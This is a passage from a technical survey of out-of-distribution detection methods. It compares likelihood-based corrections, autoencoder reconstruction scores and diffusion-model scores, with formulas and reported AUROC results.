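If unfamiliar inputs can have likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues test whether a batch of $M$ inputs belongs to the model's typical set, using the distance between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the model's entropy $H$:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - H \right|$$

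They estimate $H$ by the average negative log-likelihood of the training set, which worked better in their experiments than using samples from the model. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of size $M$ from held-out in-distribution data, compute $\hat\varepsilon$ for each, and take the 99th percentile.

Testing batches helps because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose that log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same spread for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the average for unfamiliar inputs is two standard deviations higher. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would detect about 28% of single unfamiliar inputs but more than 99.9% of batches of ten. The advantage depends on the whole batch coming from the same source. If only one of the ten inputs is unfamiliar, the detection rate falls to about 3%.

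With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It failed when the two datasets had similar average likelihoods. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. For Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new CelebA images, so no threshold could separate them reliably. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, whatever the batch size.

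The same formula with $M = 1$ gives a score for single inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found that this score had an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers but only 0.458 for faces, where the plain likelihood had reached 0.621. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs vary widely, so a face is often closer to their average than a CIFAR-10 photograph is. The score also doesn't distinguish inputs that are less likely than average from those that are more likely, which discards useful evidence when unfamiliar inputs are less likely than familiar ones, as the faces were.

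### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed scoring an input with several independently trained models. Their measure is an estimate of the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistic for comparing models. As an OOD score it is

$$S(x) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

where the mean and variance are taken over the models. The method assumes that training makes the models agree on familiar inputs and leaves them free to disagree elsewhere.

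The evidence for WAIC conflicts. Choi and colleagues reported AUROCs of 1.000 for house numbers and 0.997 for faces after training on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues, using five PixelCNN++ models, found an AUROC of only 0.146 for house numbers, and on bacterial DNA WAIC did no better than the likelihood alone. Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the performance Choi and colleagues reported.

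The formula may explain some of this. Under Glow, house numbers scored about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) higher than photographs on average, so their variance must exceed that of photographs by more than 2,290 to reverse the ranking. If the models agreed exactly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would be enough, which is only about 0.02 bits per dimension. Small differences in how the models are trained could therefore decide whether the method works. The ranking can also depend on the base of the logarithm, because changing from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

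### Likelihood regret for variational autoencoders

Xiao and colleagues developed a correction specifically for VAEs. A VAE's encoder maps an input to a distribution over short codes, described by a mean and a variance, and its decoder turns codes back into inputs. Training chooses one encoder that works well on average for all the training data. For a new input, likelihood regret measures how much a code distribution fitted to that input alone would improve the result:

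$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau_\phi(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, $\theta$ is the trained decoder, $\tau_\phi(x)$ is the code distribution that the encoder produces, and $\tau$ is any alternative. The search starts from $\tau_\phi(x)$ and improves it step by step while the decoder stays fixed. The method assumes that $\tau_\phi(x)$ is close to the best $\tau$ for in-distribution inputs and further from it for out-of-distribution ones.

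Xiao and colleagues got slightly better results by adjusting the encoder's weights for each input than by adjusting $\tau$ directly. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.875 for house numbers, compared with 0.193 for the likelihood. The AUROC was 0.994 for noise and 0.974 for single-colour images, but only 0.714 for faces and 0.691 for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

The short code is essential because it limits how closely the model can fit a single input. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder as well, the model could fit any image, familiar or not, and the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195. The search added less than 0.3 seconds per image in their experiments, about as long as estimating the likelihood itself, but a monitor that handles many inputs would need that extra time for each one.

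### Raising the entropy of unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon derived their 2026 correction from the finding that adding noise to house numbers makes a flow rank them correctly. If $Q'$ is the OOD distribution after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \ge \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

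The logarithmic term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy OOD data. It grows with $\sigma$, so enough noise guarantees that the training data have the higher average likelihood.

Kim and Yoon add more noise to inputs that look less like the training data, because noise can't be added only to OOD inputs before they have been identified. They pass each image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and compare the resulting embedding with stored embeddings of the flow's training images. If $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity, the noise has a standard deviation of $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.4$ in all the main experiments. The score is the flow's negative log-likelihood for the noisy image.

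They tested ten pairs of datasets with a residual flow. The AUROC was at least 0.92 on every pair, including those in which the unfamiliar images were more complex. But they also tested the similarity $\lambda$ without the flow, and a version that gives the flow only the noise and leaves out the image:

| Training data | OOD images | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
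| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone does as well as the full method or slightly better. Noise alone works because the amount of noise encodes the similarity, and the flow's likelihood falls as the noise grows. Kim and Yoon take this as evidence that entropy affects the likelihood more than meaning does, and they do not claim that their method outperforms similarity. As a detector, the method gets nearly all its information from a classifier trained on a large set of labelled photographs.

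One experiment tested whether the flow can add anything by replacing the real similarities with random values that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.76. With a flow trained on house numbers, the full method then reached between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did improve on the weak similarity signal. But the flow's likelihood alone had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so combining it with poorly chosen random values made detection worse.

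### Using the likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones by repeatedly taking weighted averages and products. Researchers can compute many of its properties exactly, which they can't do for most neural networks. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) showed that this doesn't make circuits robust to unfamiliar data, contrary to a common assumption, and proposed estimating the circuit's uncertainty instead.

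Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the fact that every node in a circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables. They record the likelihoods at many nodes as a vector, average it over a batch of $T$ inputs, and measure its distance from the average that the circuit predicts:

$$\Delta_T = \left\|\mu_P - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{L}(x_t)\right\|_2$$

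Here $\mathbf{L}(x)$ is the vector of node likelihoods and $\mu_P$ is its exact mean under the circuit. The circuit also gives the vector's covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$. For batches drawn from the circuit's distribution, the average of $\Delta_T^2$ is the trace of $\Sigma_P$ divided by $T$. Bhumika and colleagues use this formula and a similar one for the variance to set the threshold without held-out data.

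They trained circuits on one class at a time from five tabular datasets and treated the other classes as OOD. The target false positive rate was 5%:

| Batch size | Detection, node likelihoods | Detection, overall likelihood | Detection, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 54% | 61% |

A test on the vector of node likelihoods detects changes that a test on a single number misses, but only for batches of inputs. For single inputs it does no better than flagging 5% at random. Its advantage on small batches is also uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives a detection rate of only 37% for batches of ten with the best choice of nodes.

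Larger batches make the test more sensitive to errors in the circuit as well as to real changes in the data. Its threshold is correct for data from the circuit's distribution, but an operator needs it to work on real data, which the circuit models imperfectly. With 1,000 inputs per batch, the test wrongly flagged 18% of batches of held-out familiar data, compared with 45% for the overall likelihood and 75% for typicality. Its false alarm rate reached 82% on full-resolution handwritten digits, which are harder to model.

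*Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to compute exact p-values for the hypothesis that a single input belongs to the modelled distribution.

### The corrections compared

| Method | What it needs besides the generative model | Single inputs? | Where it fails or is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | A second model trained on damaged data | Yes | House numbers with a VAE or flow; faces after training on house numbers |
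| Compressor ratio | A lossless compressor | Yes | CIFAR-100 after CIFAR-10; noise with a VAE |
| Two thresholds | An estimate of local dimension | Yes | Faces after CIFAR-10 |
| Typicality | Held-out familiar data | Weakly; best in batches | Any data with a familiar average likelihood |
| WAIC | Several trained models | Yes | House numbers, in later tests |
| Likelihood regret | A VAE and a search for each input | Yes | Faces and scenes after CIFAR-10 |
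| Similarity-scaled noise | A pretrained classifier and stored embeddings | Yes | Inputs that the classifier finds similar to the training data |
| Node likelihoods | A probabilistic circuit for discrete data | No; needs batches | Familiar data that the circuit models poorly |

Published AUROCs for these methods are hard to compare because they come from different generative models. For example, the background ratio's AUROC for detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 was 0.930 with PixelCNN++, 0.299 with Kamkari and colleagues' flow and 0.265 with a VAE. Kim and Yoon's version for a residual flow scored 0.851.

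Most corrections that use only the generative model work best when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training data. The gains are small when both sets are about equally complex and differ in what they show, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Similarity-scaled noise is better at telling photographs from faces because the embeddings it uses come from a classifier that has learned to distinguish objects.

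### Does tuning on known OOD data build in the answer?

Several of these methods have settings that researchers choose using OOD examples, which a detector for unknown inputs supposedly lacks. Ren and colleagues tuned the mutation rate and weight penalty without the final test data, using NotMNIST for the clothing experiment and greyscale versions of the same photographs for CIFAR-10. But both substitutes resemble the test data. NotMNIST's printed letters look like the handwritten digits in the first test, and greyscale photographs are simpler than the colour originals, as the house numbers in the second test are. Tuning on them therefore favours settings that correct the kind of error the test measures.

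The method's performance depends on its settings. On NotMNIST, a dataset of letters, the nine combinations that Ren and colleagues tried gave AUROCs from 0.358 to 0.798. To tune the method without real OOD data, they also simulated some by randomly changing 2% of the pixels in clothing images. The resulting detector still reached 0.958 on handwritten digits, which they take as evidence that tuning is easy. But the same settings had scored 0.414 on NotMNIST, worse than guessing.

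The DNA experiment is less open to this objection because Ren and colleagues tuned the method on genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested it on genera discovered later. An operator could do the same, because past discoveries are available and future ones will probably differ from the training data in similar ways.

A method with no adjustable settings can still depend on choices made by people who know the test results. Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free, yet changing the compressor raised one AUROC from 0.493 to 0.997. Researchers also choose which methods to publish, and for years they have judged them on the same few pairs of datasets. Kamkari and colleagues tested methods with the datasets in each pair swapped, and their results suggest that this practice has favoured corrections for overly simple out-of-distribution data over corrections that work in both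 directions.

Every correction must assume something in advance about the out-of-distribution data, because no score computed from single inputs can work against every alternative. A fairer test would fix all settings, including thresholds, on one type of shift and report results on several others, among them dataset pairs on which the plain likelihood already works.

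## How do reconstruction scores work, and when do they miss unfamiliar inputs?

An autoencoder's encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from that code. Training reduces the average reconstruction error on the training inputs. For a new input, the OOD score is its own reconstruction error, most often the squared distance:

$$S(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

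Compressing an input into a short code forces the network to rely on regularities in the training data. The score works only if inputs without those regularities lose more information in the compression. But training minimizes error on the training inputs without requiring high error on any others.

### The simplest case

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most and rebuilds each input using only those directions. Suppose the training data lie along the line $y = x$, near the origin, and PCA keeps one direction. It rebuilds each point as the nearest point on the line. The point (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), so its squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The point (100, 100) is already on the line, so its error is zero even though it is far from the training data.

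Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove the general result. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the directions that PCA keeps, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, so that $V^\top V = I$. For centred data, PCA rebuilds a row vector $a$ as $aVV^\top$. Any vector of the form $a = cV^\top$ then comes back unchanged:

$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

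Since $c$ can have any length, inputs with zero error exist at any distance from the training data. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same subspace as PCA if it is trained to its optimum, so it also gives zero error to some inputs far from the training data.

### Squared error as part of a likelihood

Suppose the decoder's output is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the input's $d$ values. The negative log-likelihood of the input given its code $z$ is then

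$$-\ln p(x \mid z) = \frac{\|x - D(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

*Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) notes that if $\sigma$ is constant, minimising a Gaussian decoder's negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x \mid z)$, is equivalent to minimising squared error. However, $p(x \mid z)$ is not $p(x)$, so an input can fit its code $z$ perfectly even if familiar inputs never produce that code.

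A variational autoencoder accounts for the code as well. Its encoder produces a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, and training maximises this lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\ln p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the input, and the second penalises unusual codes. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a model without the second term could lower its error by giving each training input its own narrow, distant region of the code space. For a Gaussian $q$ with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the penalty is

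$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - \ln s_j^2 - 1\right)$$

The $\mu_j^2$ term raises the score of the distant point on the line. If a code is a position along the line, (100, 100) has the code 141.4, which adds $141.4^2/2$, or about 10,000 nats. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the point (1, 0) gets 25 nats from its reconstruction error and 0.25 from its code, so (100, 100) now correctly ranks as the more unfamiliar of the two.

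Trained VAEs gain much less from this penalty term. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, scored the same VAE by reconstruction error and by likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.191 by error and 0.185 by likelihood. Yoon and colleagues considered the reasons unclear. One possible reason is that the penalty helps only if unfamiliar inputs get unusual codes, which training doesn't teach the encoder to give them.

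The balance between the two terms also depends on $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$ instead of 0.1, the penalty for the error of (1, 0) would be 0.25 nats instead of 25. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) points out that researchers often fix $\sigma$ arbitrarily, which makes the likelihoods inconsistent.

### Low error far from the data

Most autoencoders are not linear, but those with ReLU units can behave linearly outside the training data. Bouman and Heskes suggest that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts as one linear map there. Hein and colleagues' proof about overconfident classifiers relies on similar behaviour. In experiments with two-dimensional data, some ReLU autoencoders reconstructed areas well outside the training data nearly perfectly. One had lower error there than in much of the area the training data occupied.

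Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which largely prevents this. But when the training data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder also had low reconstruction error in a band between them.

Bouman and Heskes then searched for failures in a convolutional autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. The network encoded each image as only two numbers, so they could decode a grid of codes and measure how well it rebuilt each resulting image. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

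This proves that such inputs exist, but not that a detector will often meet them. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the network and found that it detected the seven other digits with an AUROC of 0.866. Bouman and Heskes also report that whether the problem appeared depended on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and even the stage of training. Some regions of low error are not faults, such as one at the edge of the codes for the digit 1 that contained 1s with an unusual slant. Bouman and Heskes worry that nobody can tell from familiar data alone whether a particular network will fail, so they recommend searching for badly scored inputs before relying on it.

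### Familiar parts and simple images

Ordinary inputs can also have misleadingly low reconstruction errors. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on handwritten zeros. It rebuilt some images of other digits better than at least 48% of new zeros.

Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine digits and tested them on the tenth. The average AUROC was 0.677, but it was only 0.537 when the held-out digit was 9 and 0.131 when it was 1. They suggest that the networks can assemble these digits from parts of others. For example, a 4 on top of a 7 looks much like a 9. In the opposite test, Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on 1s, and it detected the other digits with an AUROC of 0.999. The two studies used different networks, but the asymmetry resembles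 that of likelihood scores, which miss images simpler than the training data.

The pattern is just as strong for photographs. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.175 for house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images, but 1.000 for random noise. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives the extreme example of an autoencoder whose layers add no constants, which reconstructs an all-zero image with zero error whatever its training data were.

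Reconstruction error has had more moderate results on data with few dimensions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on a simulated lunar lander, whose state consists of eight numbers, with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.705 and was not the best detector for any fault. A simple density estimate averaged 0.730, and a model that predicted the next state from the current state and action averaged 0.874.

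### How large should the code be?

A network can rebuild almost any input if its code is too large, and rebuilds even familiar inputs badly if the code is too small. Suppose the training data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. A linear autoencoder with a code of two numbers can rebuild every point in the plane, including (3, 3), which is on neither axis. With a code of one number, it can keep only one direction. If it keeps the horizontal axis, normal points on the vertical axis have large errors when they are far from the origin.

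Yamaç and colleagues prove that no linear autoencoder can avoid this dilemma, because one that rebuilds both lines perfectly must also rebuild everything in the plane they span. A nonlinear network could in principle rebuild only the two lines, but reconstruction training alone does not push it to do so.

Denouden and colleagues varied the code size for autoencoders trained on one digit at a time. These are some of the AUROCs for detecting the other nine digits:

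| Code size | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.715 |
| 256 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.699 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

For the digit 2, detection gets much worse as the code grows beyond four numbers. For 0, the trend is uneven, and for 1, the code size hardly matters. The best code size therefore depends on the data, and choosing it from results like these requires OOD examples.

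Both kinds of error appear in Yamaç and colleagues' tests on damaged photographs. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. A plain autoencoder scored about 63 decibels on clean images and almost the same on strongly blurred ones, so its error barely distinguished the two. A VAE lost fine detail and scored only 27.6 decibels on clean images. It scored 37.0 on blurred images, which have little fine detail to lose. Its squared error was therefore almost nine times lower on the blurred images, and its average AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133.

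Shrinking the code does not always help. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) studied simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It trained an autoencoder on eight measurements of jets from events that produce top quarks and tested it on hypothetical jets that contain dark matter. The AUROC was close to 0.5 with a code of six numbers, and the results were similar with two to five. The AUROC was higher early in training but fell as the network kept learning to rebuild the familiar jets.

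### Adding a distance between codes

Denouden and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the code is unusual as well as whether the rebuilt input is accurate. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code $z = E(x)$ is from the mean $\mu$ of the training codes, scaled by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$S(x) = \alpha\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} + \beta\,\ell(x)$$

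Here $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction error. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put both parts on the same scale, based on how much each varies across held-out familiar images, so setting them requires no OOD data. The point (100, 100) on the line $y = x$ still has zero error, but its code is very far from the mean. The distance is similar to the VAE's penalty on codes, except that it adapts to the codes the encoder produces.

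At the code size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 3, the AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912, but for 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The combined score also made larger codes usable. With a code of 64 numbers and training on the digit 2, its AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.696 for the error alone. With a code of 798 numbers, however, adding the distance made detection worse.

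Denouden and colleagues tested only one familiar class at a time. Distance from a single mean is less suitable when the training data form several groups, because the mean can fall in the empty space between them. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on 0s and 1s and found an image in the space between the two groups, a blend of the digits, that it rebuilt with an error of only 0.022. The lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

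A more flexible density can represent several groups. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes one such method, DAGMM, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the code and the reconstruction error together. But in Yoon and colleagues' tests with one digit left out, DAGMM had an average AUROC of 0.423, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder.

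### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Zhou argues that reconstruction error is a valid score only under two conditions. The input's code must lie among the codes of familiar inputs, and the decoder must be able to rebuild familiar inputs from their codes. A tightly restricted code space helps with the first condition but makes the second harder to meet, especially for images, which contain many details irrelevant to detection. Zhou instead rebuilds the features in the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, which mostly keep the information needed to tell the classes apart.

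This change alone made detection much worse in some tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Zhou started from an existing autoencoder method and changed it step by step:

| Method | AUROC, cropped TinyImageNet | AUROC, cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding pixels | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Rebuilding features | 0.367 | 0.075 |
| Rebuilding features, normalized error | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Full method | 0.994 | 0.990 |

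Classifiers tend to produce weaker activations for unfamiliar images, and a shorter feature vector usually has a smaller squared error. Zhou corrects this by dividing both the feature vector $f$ and its rebuilt version $\tilde f$ by the length of $f$ before comparing them:

$$\text{normalized error} = \left\|\frac{f}{\|f\|} - \frac{\tilde f}{\|f\|}\right\|$$

The full method also restricts the codes with a classification loss and measures the information lost at each layer of the encoder separately.

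The method needs a classifier trained on labelled data, and it works best when that classifier is very confident on familiar images. Zhou therefore trained without weight decay, a common technique for keeping a network's weights small. Leaving it out lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. With that network, the AUROC for the two datasets in the table was 0.971 and 0.980.

### Training the network to rebuild less

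Another approach is to train the autoencoder directly to fail on some inputs. Yamaç and colleagues give the network damaged versions of training images. One part of the loss pulls the output towards the clean image, as in an ordinary denoising autoencoder. A second part penalises outputs that are too close to the damaged input, and the required distance grows with the damage.

They trained the network with artificial blur, noise, resampling and JPEG compression. The average AUROC across 16 tests of damaged photographs rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.929. For rain, which was absent from training, it rose from 0.440 to 0.946. The gain was far smaller when the unfamiliar images showed different objects. When one CIFAR-10 class was treated as familiar and the others as OOD, the average AUROC was 0.713, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method they list. Their guarantee covers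 only the kinds of damage sampled during training, so a network may still rebuild other unfamiliar inputs well.

Yoon and colleagues' normalized autoencoder searches for the inputs that it wrongly rebuilds. It turns the reconstruction error $\ell_\theta(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega_\theta}\,e^{-\ell_\theta(x)/T}, \qquad \Omega_\theta = \int e^{-\ell_\theta(x)/T}\,dx$$

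The constant $T$ controls how sharply the density falls as the error grows. Dividing by $\Omega_\theta$ makes the density integrate to 1, so a low error on unfamiliar inputs takes probability away from the training data. Nobody can compute $\Omega_\theta$ directly for images, but training needs only its gradient. Each step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from $p_\theta$. If the network reconstructs an unfamiliar input well, that input has a high density and should appear among the samples.

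The algorithm draws a sample by starting from some input and repeatedly moving it towards lower error, adding a little noise each time. The results depend heavily on the starting point. Yoon and colleagues choose it by searching among the codes and decoding the result, because well-rebuilt inputs tend to lie near the decoder's possible outputs. With one digit left out, this raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for the digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919. Two standard ways of choosing the starting point gave averages of only 0.679 and 0.682.

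The results after training on CIFAR-10 also improved:

| OOD images | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.650 | 0.819 |

Yoon and colleagues chose the model's settings using images of handwritten digits, which are also simpler than photographs, so those settings may have favoured simple OOD images. This explains the improvement on faces less easily.

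In a normalized autoencoder, reconstruction error and likelihood rank inputs identically, since $\ln p_\theta(x) = -\ell_\theta(x)/T - \ln\Omega_\theta$. The normalized autoencoder's success on house numbers supports the view that earlier models failed at least partly because of how they were designed and trained. But because its score is a density, Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on the choice of coordinates also applies.

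### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration found normalized autoencoders hard to train on its jets. The loss is the average error on training data minus the average error on samples, so the network can keep lowering it by raising the second average. Eventually both errors grew without limit. A modified loss that rewards only keeping the two averages close prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUROC began to fall while the difference stayed near zero. The network had started to rebuild a wider range of inputs, which comparing the two averages could not reveal.

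The collaboration therefore compared the inputs themselves, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance between the training data and the network's samples rose sharply when detection began to worsen, so the researchers could use it to decide when to stop training without needing any examples of anomalies.

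Their Wasserstein normalized autoencoder minimises this distance directly. Training was stable, and the best AUROC coincided with the smallest distance. It detected anomalies as well as or better than the normalized autoencoders they had trained. It did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the method doesn't need a short code to keep the network from copying every input. It also detected top-quark jets after training on the hypothetical dark-matter jets, so it worked in both directions.

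Scoring a new input takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder, but training can take up to ten times as long as it did for the earlier normalized version. The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions, $d$. The error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from $n$ samples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples for the eight jet measurements, and an impossible number for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The collaboration suggests avoiding this problem by replacing the exact distance with an average over one-dimensional projections of the data. It has tested its method only on simulated jets.

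## What do diffusion models add to density and reconstruction scores?

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Training adds Gaussian noise $z$ to a clean input $x$,

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma z$$

and a neural network $D$, the denoiser, estimates $x$ from the noisy version $x_\sigma$ and the noise level $\sigma$. The levels range from barely visible noise to noise that hides the input completely. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The same denoiser can supply both kinds of OOD score. It rebuilds inputs, as an autoencoder does, and its corrections contain information about the density of the training data.

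### The denoiser measures a slope

The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma]$, the average of all clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. The density of noisy data is

$$p_\sigma(x_\sigma) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(x_\sigma;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

The gradient of the Gaussian with respect to $x_\sigma$ is the Gaussian itself times $(x - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$. Taking the gradient of both sides and dividing by $p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ therefore gives

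$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma] - x_\sigma}{\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call the left-hand side the score function, a name unrelated to OOD scores. It points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the slope. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$D(x_\sigma) - x_\sigma = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

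The denoiser's correction equals the noise variance times the score function. Suppose the training data follow a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The noisy data have variance 5, so the slope of their log-density at $x_\sigma = 5$ is $-5/5 = -1$. The denoiser moves the point by $-1$, to 4.

A slope says little about height. If 99.9% of the training data lie close to 0 and the other 0.1% lie equally close to 100, the density is 999 times higher at the first peak than at the second. But the slope is zero at both peaks, so the denoiser leaves both points where they are. The error of a single denoising step has the same limitation, since Tweedie's formula turns it into

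$$\|x - D(x_\sigma)\| = \sigma\,\|z + \sigma \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)\|$$

### Errors at all noise levels bound the likelihood

Combining many noise levels recovers the height. The negative log-likelihood has the upper bound

$$-\ln p(x) \le \int \sigma^{-3}\, \mathbb{E}_z\|x - D(x + \sigma z)\|^2\, d\sigma + C$$

where $C$ covers the two ends of the range of noise levels and hardly depends on $x$ if the range is wide. For the bell curve with variance 4, the average squared error at noise level $\sigma$ is

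$$\frac{\sigma^4 x^2}{(4+\sigma^2)^2} + \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(4+\sigma^2)^2}$$

The second term is the same for every input. Weighting the first term by $\sigma^{-3}$ and integrating over all noise levels gives $x^2/8$, which is exactly how much the negative log-density rises between the centre and $x$.

The weights favour fine detail. An error at $\sigma = 0.1$ counts a million times as much as an equally large error at $\sigma = 10$, where only the coarse structure of an image is visible. This gives some reason to expect the likelihood to depend on local pixel statistics, as it does in flows.

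A diffusion model also defines a deterministic path from data to noise, called the probability flow, which gives an exact likelihood instead of a bound. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) note that this likelihood still has the weaknesses of other likelihood scores.

Published results confirm that the older failures remain. *SCOPED* reports an AUROC of 0.091 for the diffusion likelihood when CIFAR-10 is familiar and house numbers are OOD, and 0.990 when the two datasets swap roles. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it is 0.521. Subtracting the compressed file size again helps in only one direction, raising the 0.091 to 0.921 but lowering the 0.990 to 0.080.

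In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that likelihoods overlapped for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.558. For house numbers, however, they measured 0.545 instead of 0.091, and only 0.635 in the reverse direction, where likelihood normally works almost perfectly. They used different diffusion models, and the implementation evidently matters a great deal.

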